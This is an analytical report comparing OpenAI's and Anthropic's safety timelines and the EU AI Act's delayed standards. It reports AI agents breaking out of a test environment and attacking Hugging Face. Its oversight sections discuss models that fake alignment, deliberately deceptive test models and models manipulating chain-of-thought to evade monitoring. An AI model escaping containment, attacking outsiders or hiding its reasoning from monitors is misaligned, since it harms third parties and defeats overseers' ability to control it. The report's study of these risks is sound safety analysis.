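- **Scalable oversight** uses AI to help people judge the work of other AIs. The team also wanted to know how training on tasks that people can judge carries over to tasks that they can't.
- **Automated interpretability** uses AI to look for signs of trouble inside a model, alongside automated searches for bad behaviour.
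- **Adversarial testing** means deliberately training misaligned models and checking that the other techniques catch them.

In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Filan (2023) asked Leike where the Superalignment team needed to be after two years. Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, answered by working backward from the deadline.

| Date | What had to be ready | What has happened |
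| --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-2025 | Techniques for aligning the automated researcher | OpenAI had closed the team a year earlier |
| Mid-2026 | The automated researcher, mostly finished | OpenAI announced a "research intern" in September 2026 |
| Mid-2027 | A solution for superintelligence | OpenAI said in September 2026 that it didn't yet know how to make fully self-improving AI safe |

This gave the team about two years for research, followed by two years that Leike expected to be mostly engineering. Like ControlAI's 20 years, the four-year deadline was partly meant to force ambition, but Leike also wanted a result early enough to be useful if AI advanced quickly. He did not calculate the deadline by adding up estimates for each step.

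The schedule depended on other people building a model clever enough to do alignment research. GPT-4 wasn't good enough, and Leike's team wasn't trying to make a better model because he assumed that plenty of others would. If that model came late, the team would miss its date, but superintelligence would probably be late too, so the delay would do little harm. It would be dangerous if a capable model arrived before anyone knew how to trust it.

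### Knowing when to trust the automated researcher

Leike wanted to automate 99 or 99.9 per cent of alignment work. The share left to people limits how much faster the work can go. If they still do 1 per cent of it at their old pace, total output can rise at most a hundredfold.

People couldn't check a hundred times as much research in detail. Leike answered that judging research is easier than producing it, and that an AI assistant can make judging easier still. If the assistant points to a bug in a program, a person only has to confirm that the bug is there.

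He also proposed a way to measure whether such assistants leave out flaws they can detect. Researchers plant a subtle flaw in a piece of work, then train one version of a model to distinguish the flawed work from the original. They ask another version to write a critique, and compare how often each identifies the flaw. If the first version does much better, the model contains information about flaws that its critiques omit. Leike called this difference the discriminator-critique gap. A small gap would be somewhat reassuring, and researchers could measure the gap even on tasks too hard for them to do.

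Filan objected that the training might reward critiques that merely sound right to people. Leike agreed that this was a danger and wanted to measure it by training a deceptive model on purpose and checking whether the oversight caught it. The test is sensible, but a model trained to deceive may be easier to catch than one that became deceptive in some other way.

Filan also asked what would be left to solve once OpenAI had aligned a researcher that capable. Leike replied that superintelligence would be far more general and would require much more confidence, perhaps even mathematical proof. The first automated researcher would first work out how to align its successor, which would then continue the work. The plan is therefore most vulnerable when people decide whether to trust the first researcher, because a flaw they missed in it could affect every later generation.

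### What the team published, and the dispute over compute

OpenAI researchers had begun this work before the team existed, using GPT-4 to write an explanation of what each neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model, responds to. Leike conceded that the explanations generally weren't very good. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model successfully supervised a stronger one, as a rough stand-in for people supervising superintelligence.

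Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company reassigned their team's remaining staff, about 25 people. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported OpenAI's explanation that it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research teams and had started weeks earlier. But Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute.

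Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, reported that the team had never received close to a fifth of the compute, according to about six people familiar with it. Managers routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips. Most of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman, who soon returned, but one said it had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

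The promise was also badly defined. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or perhaps 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. In the announcement, OpenAI dedicated the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, to which it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted other teams' work. On the most generous reading, OpenAI could not have broken the promise until 2027, however little the team had received by then. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, so it could easily have set a quarterly minimum, which would have exposed a shortfall within months.

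### The research intern arrives on time

Altman announced the new targets on a livestream in October 2025. He called an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 "plausible", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* also quotes him saying, "We may totally fail at this goal". At the same event, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, presented a five-layer safety model, ranging from an AI's values to the safety of the whole system. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* gives dates for the two capability targets but none for the safety layers.

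On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first target "according to our measurements". It defines a research intern as an AI system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

This standard dates back to at least March, when Pachocki described the intern in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026) in terms of tasks that take a person a few days. The earliest description, from October 2025, was more demanding than the September definition, which doesn't require the intern to propose anything. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that Pachocki wanted the intern to handle whole packages of work and reliably propose follow-on experiments.

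By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, the best-known figure in the announcement. OpenAI counted every eight hours of running time as one agent-workday, so an agent that runs day and night completes three every 24 hours. The figure therefore amounts to roughly one agent per member of staff running around the clock. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described it as more than three days of research output, but some of the running time may have produced nothing useful.

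OpenAI's figures on task success are more relevant and show clear limits. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. The definition covers tasks several times longer, for which the text of the announcement gives no success rate. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' work. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI noted that its available compute had also grown a great deal.

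The claim could still be true. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, had already said in The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors* that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. Needing help during a day's work also doesn't stop someone from being an intern. But the definition requires only that the system "can" do such tasks, and doesn't specify how often it must succeed or how much help it may have.

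### Who wrote the test and who marked it

Gear Live (2026) complained that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. OpenAI also partly automated the grading, using an AI agent to classify whether its other agents had succeeded. It left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, so if agents fail more often in those sessions, the published success rates are too high.

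OpenAI published figures that weaken its own case, which counts in its favour. But outsiders can't repeat the measurements, and the company has an interest in meeting its targets. Leike told Filan in 2023 that his own team was badly placed to audit OpenAI because people easily convince themselves of what they have an incentive to believe. An outside evaluator could have settled whether OpenAI met its targets by using a fixed set of multi-day tasks, an agreed pass rate and a limit on human help.

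OpenAI has even more room to decide whether it has met its 2028 target, because the result depends on how it measures research. Altman said in October 2025 that the company wanted to build a true automated AI researcher "and define what that means", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. Pachocki described a system that could form hypotheses, run experiments and write up the results with little supervision. By June 2026, Altman and Pachocki (2026) were saying only, in *Built for broad benefit*, that AI systems might do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, working with its staff. Agents already do about three-quarters of the work if it is measured by running time (3.1 parts out of 4.1), but very little if it is measured by who decides what to study.

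### Why alignment had no such test

A system can show that it is able to do a three-day research task by completing one, and failures are often easy to see because the program crashes or the results make no sense. Alignment is harder to demonstrate, because an aligned superintelligence would have to behave well in situations that nobody had tested, including those in which it could get away with behaving badly. A model that only pretended to be aligned could pass the same demonstrations as an aligned one.

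In 2023 there was also no superintelligence to test, and no set of correct answers for checking alignment research. Leike told Filan that alignment researchers disagreed so much that he would hesitate to use their judgements as training data. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that current training methods generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure.

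OpenAI gave one criterion for success, in a footnote to the 2023 announcement. Solving the problem included providing evidence and arguments that would convince the machine learning and safety community. This was better than the 2026 arrangement in one way, because outsiders would have been the judges. But OpenAI didn't say who belonged to that community, how many of them it had to convince, or what would happen if they were split. Leike worried about such a split, and imagined a system that was probably safe, a few experts who still had doubts, and a company losing a billion dollars for every week it waited.

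OpenAI could have made this vague goal more specific by requiring that, by mid-2025, its oversight methods catch an agreed share of flaws planted by outside researchers. Failing that test would have shown that the plan was behind schedule while there were still two years left, although passing would not have proved that the methods would work on superintelligence.

### What has replaced the 2027 goal

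Leike said in 2023 that if the team missed its goal, OpenAI would have to tell the public. The goal is due in mid-2027, about seven months from now, but OpenAI's main statements on its research plans in June and September 2026 don't mention it. (Anthropic has retired a dated alignment goal of its own.) In September OpenAI wrote that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to aligned, full recursive self-improvement, in which AIs design and build their own successors. Pachocki wrote that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model's training carries over to new situations, and are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

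OpenAI's main way of checking for misalignment is also getting less reliable. The company monitors a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes while it works. OpenAI avoids training on this reasoning directly, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki reports that newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without written reasoning.

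OpenAI still intends to build an automated researcher and work with it on alignment, as it planned in 2023. It has set a date for the researcher but no longer has a deadline for solving alignment. The intern cannot take over the alignment work. In *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, an interview transcribed by thetranscriptdesk, Pachocki said he didn't expect any system in 2026 that people could simply tell to "go solve alignment".

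OpenAI has announced no milestone for the techniques needed to align its automated researcher, but Leike's spacing suggests a rough date. He wanted the techniques ready a year before the researcher was mostly finished. If OpenAI's researcher arrives in March 2028, a year before the deal in Plan A, the techniques would have to be ready by March 2027, three months from now.

In its place, the company promises to slow or stop whenever continuing would pose an unacceptable risk. It did so in the summer of 2026, when it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release after its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In August it restricted work on its new model, GPT-6 Astra, because early evidence suggested the model might have critical cyber capabilities.

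The interruptions were real, but the August restrictions had little effect on total training. Over the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, and other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. A company can therefore restrict its most dangerous model and continue most of its research on others. Pachocki wants mandatory safety standards enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies. Until those exist, OpenAI itself decides when a risk has become unacceptable, as it did when judging that the intern had arrived.

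## Anthropic's safety roadmap: from capability thresholds to target dates

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to settle in advance when a risk would be unacceptable. The policy listed abilities that a model must not have until stronger safeguards were ready. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced much of that design with a public list of dated goals, which it doesn't promise to meet. It has met most of the goals that have come due. But its main security goal isn't due until July 2027, and it thinks AI might be able to automate the work of top research teams before then, as soon as early 2027.

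### Safeguards that come due with a capability

Under the original policy, the safeguards a model needed depended on its abilities. Anthropic sorted the safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each stricter than the last. If a model crossed a threshold and Anthropic couldn't meet the matching level, the company was supposed to pause. The table lists the main thresholds from the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite.

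| A model that can... | ...requires |
| --- | --- |
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction | ASL-3 |
| Substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme | Probably ASL-4, with details to follow |
| Fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the risks from misaligned goals are acceptable |
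| Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, meant to stop theft by states |

The thresholds had no calendar dates. Each safeguard was due on the day a model reached its threshold, so Anthropic had to start work early enough to finish by then. It tested models regularly to get some warning, and if it couldn't show that a model was below a threshold, it treated the model as having crossed it.

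This can work when the company knows what it has to build. But Anthropic defined only ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail. It deliberately left ASL-4 and above mostly blank, hoping to fill them in as models got closer. A company can't estimate how long a safeguard will take to build before specifying it, so Anthropic could not work out when to start on ASL-4.

### Bowman's Checklist

In September 2024 Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic, published "The Checklist", a personal view of what a company in Anthropic's position would have to do. It was not company policy, and Bowman expected most colleagues to disagree with at least a few points. "The Checklist" is closer to a backcast than the RSP is, because it assigns about 25 goals to stages of AI capability and explains why some had to come before others.

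The first stage lasts until AI can fill any job that a person could do remotely, including AI research. In the second, such AI exists but isn't dramatically better than people. In the third, AI is broadly superhuman, and Bowman's list for that stage is empty. By then, a misaligned system could undermine a company's defences too quickly for people to recover from a major mistake, and Bowman hoped governments would be making the big decisions.

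Researchers therefore have to solve the core problems of alignment by the end of the second stage. Like OpenAI, Bowman expected automated researchers to do much of this work. To use them safely, people must first largely align roughly human-level AI and build safeguards that would hold even if a model tried to cause harm, both during the first stage. Developers also need good tests for ASL-4 by the time models reach ASL-3, because a reliable test takes many attempts to build.

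Security measures follow the same order. Protection against all but the most sophisticated state attacks has to be ready by the time AI can do any remote job. Defending against the world's best attackers comes during the second stage and probably requires disconnecting important computers from outside networks.

One reader objected that this last step came too late. The reader thought the most capable states would want to steal AI once it made research more than five times as productive, so the strongest security had to be ready by then. Bowman's argument supports this, because he expected the model weights at that stage to be among the most sought-after resources in history.

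Bowman also suggested a way to judge any safety policy, which he named the LeCun Test after the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Suppose another company adopts the policy and puts someone in charge who thinks the dangers are mostly nonsense. A good policy would still keep that company safe, or at least make any failure obvious. Bowman doubted that the RSP could pass without respected outside organisations to judge whether a system was safe.

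### Why the thresholds didn't work as planned

Parts of the 2023 design worked. Anthropic built better filters against misuse because it needed to meet ASL-3, and it activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first RSP. But Anthropic (2026) wrote when it announced version 3.0 that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected.

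Biology was its main example. Claude models now passed most of the tests Anthropic could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

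The threshold for AI research was no clearer. In February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgements than it would have liked.

Anthropic had known in 2023 that one company might be unable to provide the highest safeguards. It hoped that clear evidence of a crossed threshold would persuade governments and other companies to help. But the evidence was unclear, which weakened the case for helping, and US politics had meanwhile shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic would therefore have had to provide the highest safeguards alone, and the research organisation RAND had described the top security standard in its own study as "currently not possible".

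*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out another fault in the old design. Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force the company into expensive safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic rewrote the policy rather than fill in ASL-4 and ASL-5 with requirements it could easily meet, because easy requirements would have defeated the policy's purpose.

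The rewrite didn't remove the ambiguity. In version 3.0, the threshold for automated research was AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic clarified this in April and revised it again in July, when it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A model now crosses it in one of two ways:

- It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
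- AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further.

Doubling is a demanding standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the example of a normal year in which chips and algorithms each improve threefold, for a ninefold gain overall. At double speed, a year would bring two ninefold gains, or 81-fold. Progress must also double relative to the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic has seen without much help from AI. If AI sped up research a great deal while other sources of progress slowed, the total might not double. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, reasoning that such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. That is defensible for a threshold meant to catch runaway self-improvement, but AI could be doing a large share of the research before the threshold applied.

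### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

Version 3.0 separated the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry needs. The table summarises both sets as of version 3.4.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every leading developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
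| Novel weapons of these kinds | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced attackers |
| Possible sabotage by AI in high-stakes settings | Report on capabilities, monitoring and risk | A strong argument that AI won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automated research | Finish several security, monitoring and testing projects, and report on them | A strong argument covering top states, malicious insiders (including the chief executive) and the AI itself |

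In the last row, Anthropic's plan lists work to do, while the recommendation describes what a developer must be able to show. Anthropic could finish every project and still have no convincing argument that its AI was safe. It acknowledges this gap, writing that it can't, on its own, guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead with a model that crosses the automated research threshold and can't yet argue that the risk is contained. The second is when all its competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic can't yet. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. In other cases, it would "strongly consider" pausing but has no obligation to.

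### The public log

The rewritten policy also requires Anthropic to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals meant to be ambitious but achievable. Anthropic describes the roadmap as a "forcing function", the phrase Miotti used for ControlAI's 20 years. The company keeps a dated record of every change and archives old goals in their original wording.

| Goal | Target when first dated | Outcome by 19 October 2026 |
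| --- | --- | --- |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March |
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| First phase of an isolated research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then judged broadly achieved |
| Roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Declared fulfilled 8 July |
| Prototype for verifying inference | 30 September 2026 | Judged achieved |
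| Measures to keep Claude in line with its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired |
| Automated red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | Finished 6 October |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Central records and AI monitoring of all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Open |
| Framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Open |
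| Broad security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open, with physical and platform security added |

The isolated environment is a small-scale trial of how Anthropic would work under extreme security, for example with its research computers cut off from other networks. The first phase was to list the necessary parts and make early estimates of cost and time. In May, Anthropic delayed it by four and a half months so that staff could work on the broad security improvements. The company also said it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive.

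By October the team had made the inventory and built prototype isolated environments to find out how much they would slow people down. It had done little on physical security, which was part of the original idea. In the log, Anthropic mentions the systems that would take longest to change but doesn't publish how long they would take, which a planner needs to know to set a latest start date. By then Anthropic had become somewhat more hopeful and planned to run some inference in isolated environments soon.

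The inference prototype runs on Anthropic's live systems and checks that outputs came from a particular set of weights. This protects against someone secretly altering a model after training, whether to sabotage Anthropic's work or to make the model serve other aims. While building the prototype, the team added digital signatures to all internal traffic of tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. The signatures have already caught one harmless fault. Under a treaty, a similar check could confirm which model a data centre was running, if a rival government trusted the equipment.

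The automated red-teaming result is the most impressive in the log. Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways around its safeguards, and it wanted an internal method that found at least as much as all of them combined. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that in February the company had only "moderate confidence" of managing this. Anthropic tested the finished system on eight questions from its bounty programme, against three generations of the filters that block help with biological weapons. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

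The test was fairly strict because the system had to compete with the best entry each time. But Anthropic set the goal to prepare for attackers more sophisticated than bounty hunters, including state-sponsored teams, and nobody has compared the system with such attackers. Finding a jailbreak also doesn't fix it, and an attacker with a similar system could presumably search just as quickly.

### The alignment goal that Anthropic retired

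Claude's constitution is a public document describing how Anthropic wants the model to behave. The roadmap's alignment goal was to check training data against the constitution, test each model's behaviour, and challenge the company's own arguments that its models were safe. Anthropic achieved much of this goal, which was far more modest than OpenAI's plan to solve superintelligence alignment by 2027. The constitution is up to date, and safety reports on recent models include evidence from interpretability research.

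Two parts fell short. Anthropic tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models, but less extensively than it had intended. It also checked a sample of its training data, found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and stopped checking routinely. The goal covered only problems that Claude could detect, so finding nothing may mean either that the data were fine or that Claude couldn't see what was wrong.

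Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October, 18 days after it was due, and said it was still thinking about which alignment goals would be most useful. It has promised to keep the public constitution current but, like OpenAI, now has no dated goal for alignment.

### Two policy goals due within six weeks

The first open policy goal, due on 15 December, is a proposal for how governments can support embedded evaluators. These are outsiders who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. The second, due a month later, is a framework for controlling the pace of AI development. Anthropic can hardly fail to meet the second goal, because it promised either to publish a proposal or to explain why it hadn't.

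In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), set out an "early outline" of legislation that covers both subjects. The outline includes embedded evaluators, a general slowing of the frontier, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic may decide that this outline, or an expanded version, meets the goals, much as it counted its Advanced AI Framework in July as the promised roadmap for policymakers.

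Anthropic will also voluntarily wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and this period could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which is more than four times as long.

Anthropic is delaying its next model too, though reports differ on what is being delayed. Parekh describes a delay of at least six weeks to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general release. The difference matters because a company can use an unreleased model for its own research. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson,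 2026) reports that Amodei said he could extend the delay if safety and security progress was unsatisfactory by January.

### Security comes after the models that need it

Anthropic's roadmap includes a forecast that can serve as a deadline. The company considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its AI could take over or enormously speed up the work of large teams of leading researchers in fields such as weapons development and AI. Anthropic expects to have achieved most of its goals by then, and it lists the important ones.

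Most of that list looks achievable. The two ambitious security projects have produced prototypes, the red-teaming system works, and Anthropic has published its policy framework. Automated attack investigations and the monitoring of internal AI development are both due on 1 January, which leaves little or no margin. The list also includes consistent alignment audits, although Anthropic has retired the goal that covered them.

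The list omits the broad security improvements, which are the main defence against someone stealing or tampering with the models. They aren't due until 1 July 2027, which will be six months late if automated research arrives in January and three months late if it arrives at the end of March. Even by July, Anthropic aims to complete only "a strong majority" of them. It also doesn't claim that they would meet its own recommendation for AI at this level, which is security that can withstand most attacks by states.

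A six-week delay would cover less than a quarter of a six-month gap, even if it postponed automated research by the full six weeks. Anthropic could also be wrong about early 2027, which it gives only as a possibility. But the reason to prepare by the earliest plausible date is that a company can't secure a model after someone has stolen it.

This is the weakest part of the roadmap, and the rewrite made it easier for Anthropic to tolerate. Version 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security for AI that dramatically sped up AI progress. If that security was late, Anthropic had to pause or use an escape clause that applied when rivals had weaker safeguards. Now it can miss the July target without pausing. Bowman put strong protection against states before AI that can take over research, and that order has been reversed without anyone deciding to reverse it.

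### The case for goals that don't bind

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but they came to see it more favourably. Honouring the commitment might have left Anthropic behind less careful companies, and keeping it but then using the escape clause would have given Anthropic a reason to play down the risk its models added. They prefer a company that admits its limits to one that retains commitments it won't honour. They had never thought a pause was likely, and they note that Anthropic didn't weaken any safeguard already in use.

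The log supports their point about transparency. When Anthropic moved a date or dropped a goal, it said so and gave a reason, whereas OpenAI didn't mention its 2027 alignment goal in its main 2026 statements on its research plans. Every full-time Anthropic employee can also read the unredacted roadmap, so many people would notice if the public version were misleading.

But a public record is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than a pause. Williams and Freund think a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed governments to act. A report in which the company admits to unacceptable risk while justifying deployment would not have the same effect. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

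They also worry about other companies, many of which modelled their policies on Anthropic's. A rival could cite the rewrite to justify dropping its own promise to pause, without publishing a roadmap or risk reports in return. The LeCun Test shows how weak the remaining commitments would be. A company that thought the dangers were nonsense could adopt the new policy, set itself easy goals and publish a log showing that it had met them.

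Outside reviewers would make this harder. Version 3.4 requires an external review of a risk report if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits important information. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, so the ambiguity that undermined the old policy also affects this requirement. The company must also arrange a review if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, asks for one, though that review may be private. Anthropic has gone further than these rules require. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), in October it began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its findings.

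Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. It pays for this work itself, but Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. The proposal due on 15 December is supposed to address funding, access and independence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluators may not achieve much if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

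Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could still bind itself with less demanding commitments, such as a minimum level of staff or funding for each goal. It could sensibly start with security, by promising not to use a model for large-scale automated research until it had finished the security improvements now due in July. That would again put the improvements before the research, even if both dates moved.

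## Deadlines set before the standards existed: the EU AI Act and the White House Accord

Anthropic can move a date in its roadmap by adding an entry to its log, but the European Union had to amend a law to move the main deadline in its AI Act. The amendment took effect six days before the original deadline. Companies were supposed to be able to show by that date that their high-risk AI systems met the Act's requirements, but the technical standards for showing this were late. The White House has since agreed to a much smaller timetable with six companies, and it has a similar fault. The companies are to hire outside auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards for the controls those auditors will check.

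### The chain behind August 2026

The Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) summarises it. Its heaviest duties fall on two groups of high-risk systems: AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Under the original schedule, the duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the first group and a year later for the second.

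Before selling a high-risk system, a developer must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. These requirements are broad. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies, write them at the European Commission's request, and the Commission then lists them in the EU's Official Journal. Once a standard is listed, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

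| Step | Original date | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commission requests the standards | May 2023 | Done |
| CEN and CENELEC deliver them | 30 April 2025 | Missed; by October 2025 the target was the last quarter of 2026 |
| Commission explains which systems count as high-risk | 2 February 2026 | Missed |
| Duties begin for sensitive uses | 2 August 2026 | Moved to 2 December 2027 |
| Duties begin for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Moved to 2 August 2028 |

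Under the original dates, companies had a reasonable 15 months between the deadline for the standards and the first duties. But the standards bodies had less than two years to write the standards, and a European standard commonly takes about three. To allow three years before the April 2025 deadline, the Commission would have had to request the standards in spring 2022, when the Parliament and the member states were still working out their positions on the Act. Nobody could have said then exactly what the standards had to cover. Even the actual request, in May 2023, came more than a year before the Act's final text.

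The work also required more than adapting existing standards. International standards on AI risk mostly help an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, whereas the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. The committee had to reach consensus among national delegations on how to test for those risks. Its first draft of a harmonised standard, on quality management, went out for public comment at the end of October 2025, six months after the whole set was due. That month CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, which included letting a standard skip its final vote if members had already approved it at the comment stage.

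The standards are voluntary, and most developers of systems for sensitive uses may assess their own products against the text of the Act. A company could have complied in August 2026 by writing its own justification for every choice, but a regulator might have disagreed, and the company might have had to redo much of the work once the standards were published. Developers of some biometric systems depended more on the standards, because they have to use an outside assessment body if they can't apply harmonised standards.

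### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Companies had long been asking for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and ASML, called for a two-year pause. The Commission ruled one out that week, but in November it proposed a postponement in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval by the end of that month, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. The amendment came into force on 27 July.

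The Commission had first proposed tying the duties to the standards. The duties would begin six months after it confirmed that standards or other adequate support were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, they would begin 12 months after that confirmation, and no later than 2 August 2028. Parliament and Council kept only the final dates. This made the law more predictable and removed only the possibility of an earlier start. Under both versions, the duties would apply by those dates even if the standards were still unfinished.

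The changes were officially meant to help companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The best argument for delay was that companies would otherwise have paid to comply with requirements before it was clear what they meant in practice. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported that banks, which use AI to decide who gets credit, welcomed the extra time, though their duty to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot still began in August.

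There were good arguments against the delay. People who apply for jobs or loans must wait another 16 months for protections that the EU had already decided they needed. The Act also generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, so a hiring system sold in 2027 may escape duties it would have had to meet under the original timetable. The delay also rewarded companies that had waited over those that had prepared.

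Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects from the opposite direction, arguing that the Act's real fault is demanding too much of high-risk systems. Raposo considers the Omnibus mostly cosmetic and says Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". That is a little harsh, since the missing standards needed time. But Raposo is right that postponing the requirements leaves them about as hard to turn into standards as before.

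### Are the standards now on course?

If CEN and CENELEC deliver all the standards by the end of December 2026, as they planned in October 2025, companies will have 11 months before the first duties begin. They would have had 15 months under the original schedule, but the standards will have been delayed by 20 months and the duties by only 16.

The Commission's own proposal provides a way to judge whether this is enough. If companies need six months with finished standards for sensitive uses, those standards have to be available by 2 June 2027. If they need 12 months for regulated products, the date is 2 August 2027. The plan therefore leaves about five months to spare before the first date and seven before the second. In that time the Commission also has to check the standards, possibly ask for changes, and list them in the Official Journal. A further delay a third as long as the last one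 would use up the margin for sensitive uses.

So the new dates are achievable but tight, and finishing and listing the standards is still the step most likely to fail. If the standards don't arrive or aren't good enough, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" that have the same legal effect. But those also take time to write, so the Commission would have to start well before it knew for certain that the standards would be late again.

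### The code of practice came late but in time

A code of practice was to explain how developers could meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These include safety duties for the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The code was due on 2 May 2025. The Commission published it on 10 July, almost ten weeks late, and the duties began as planned on 2 August.

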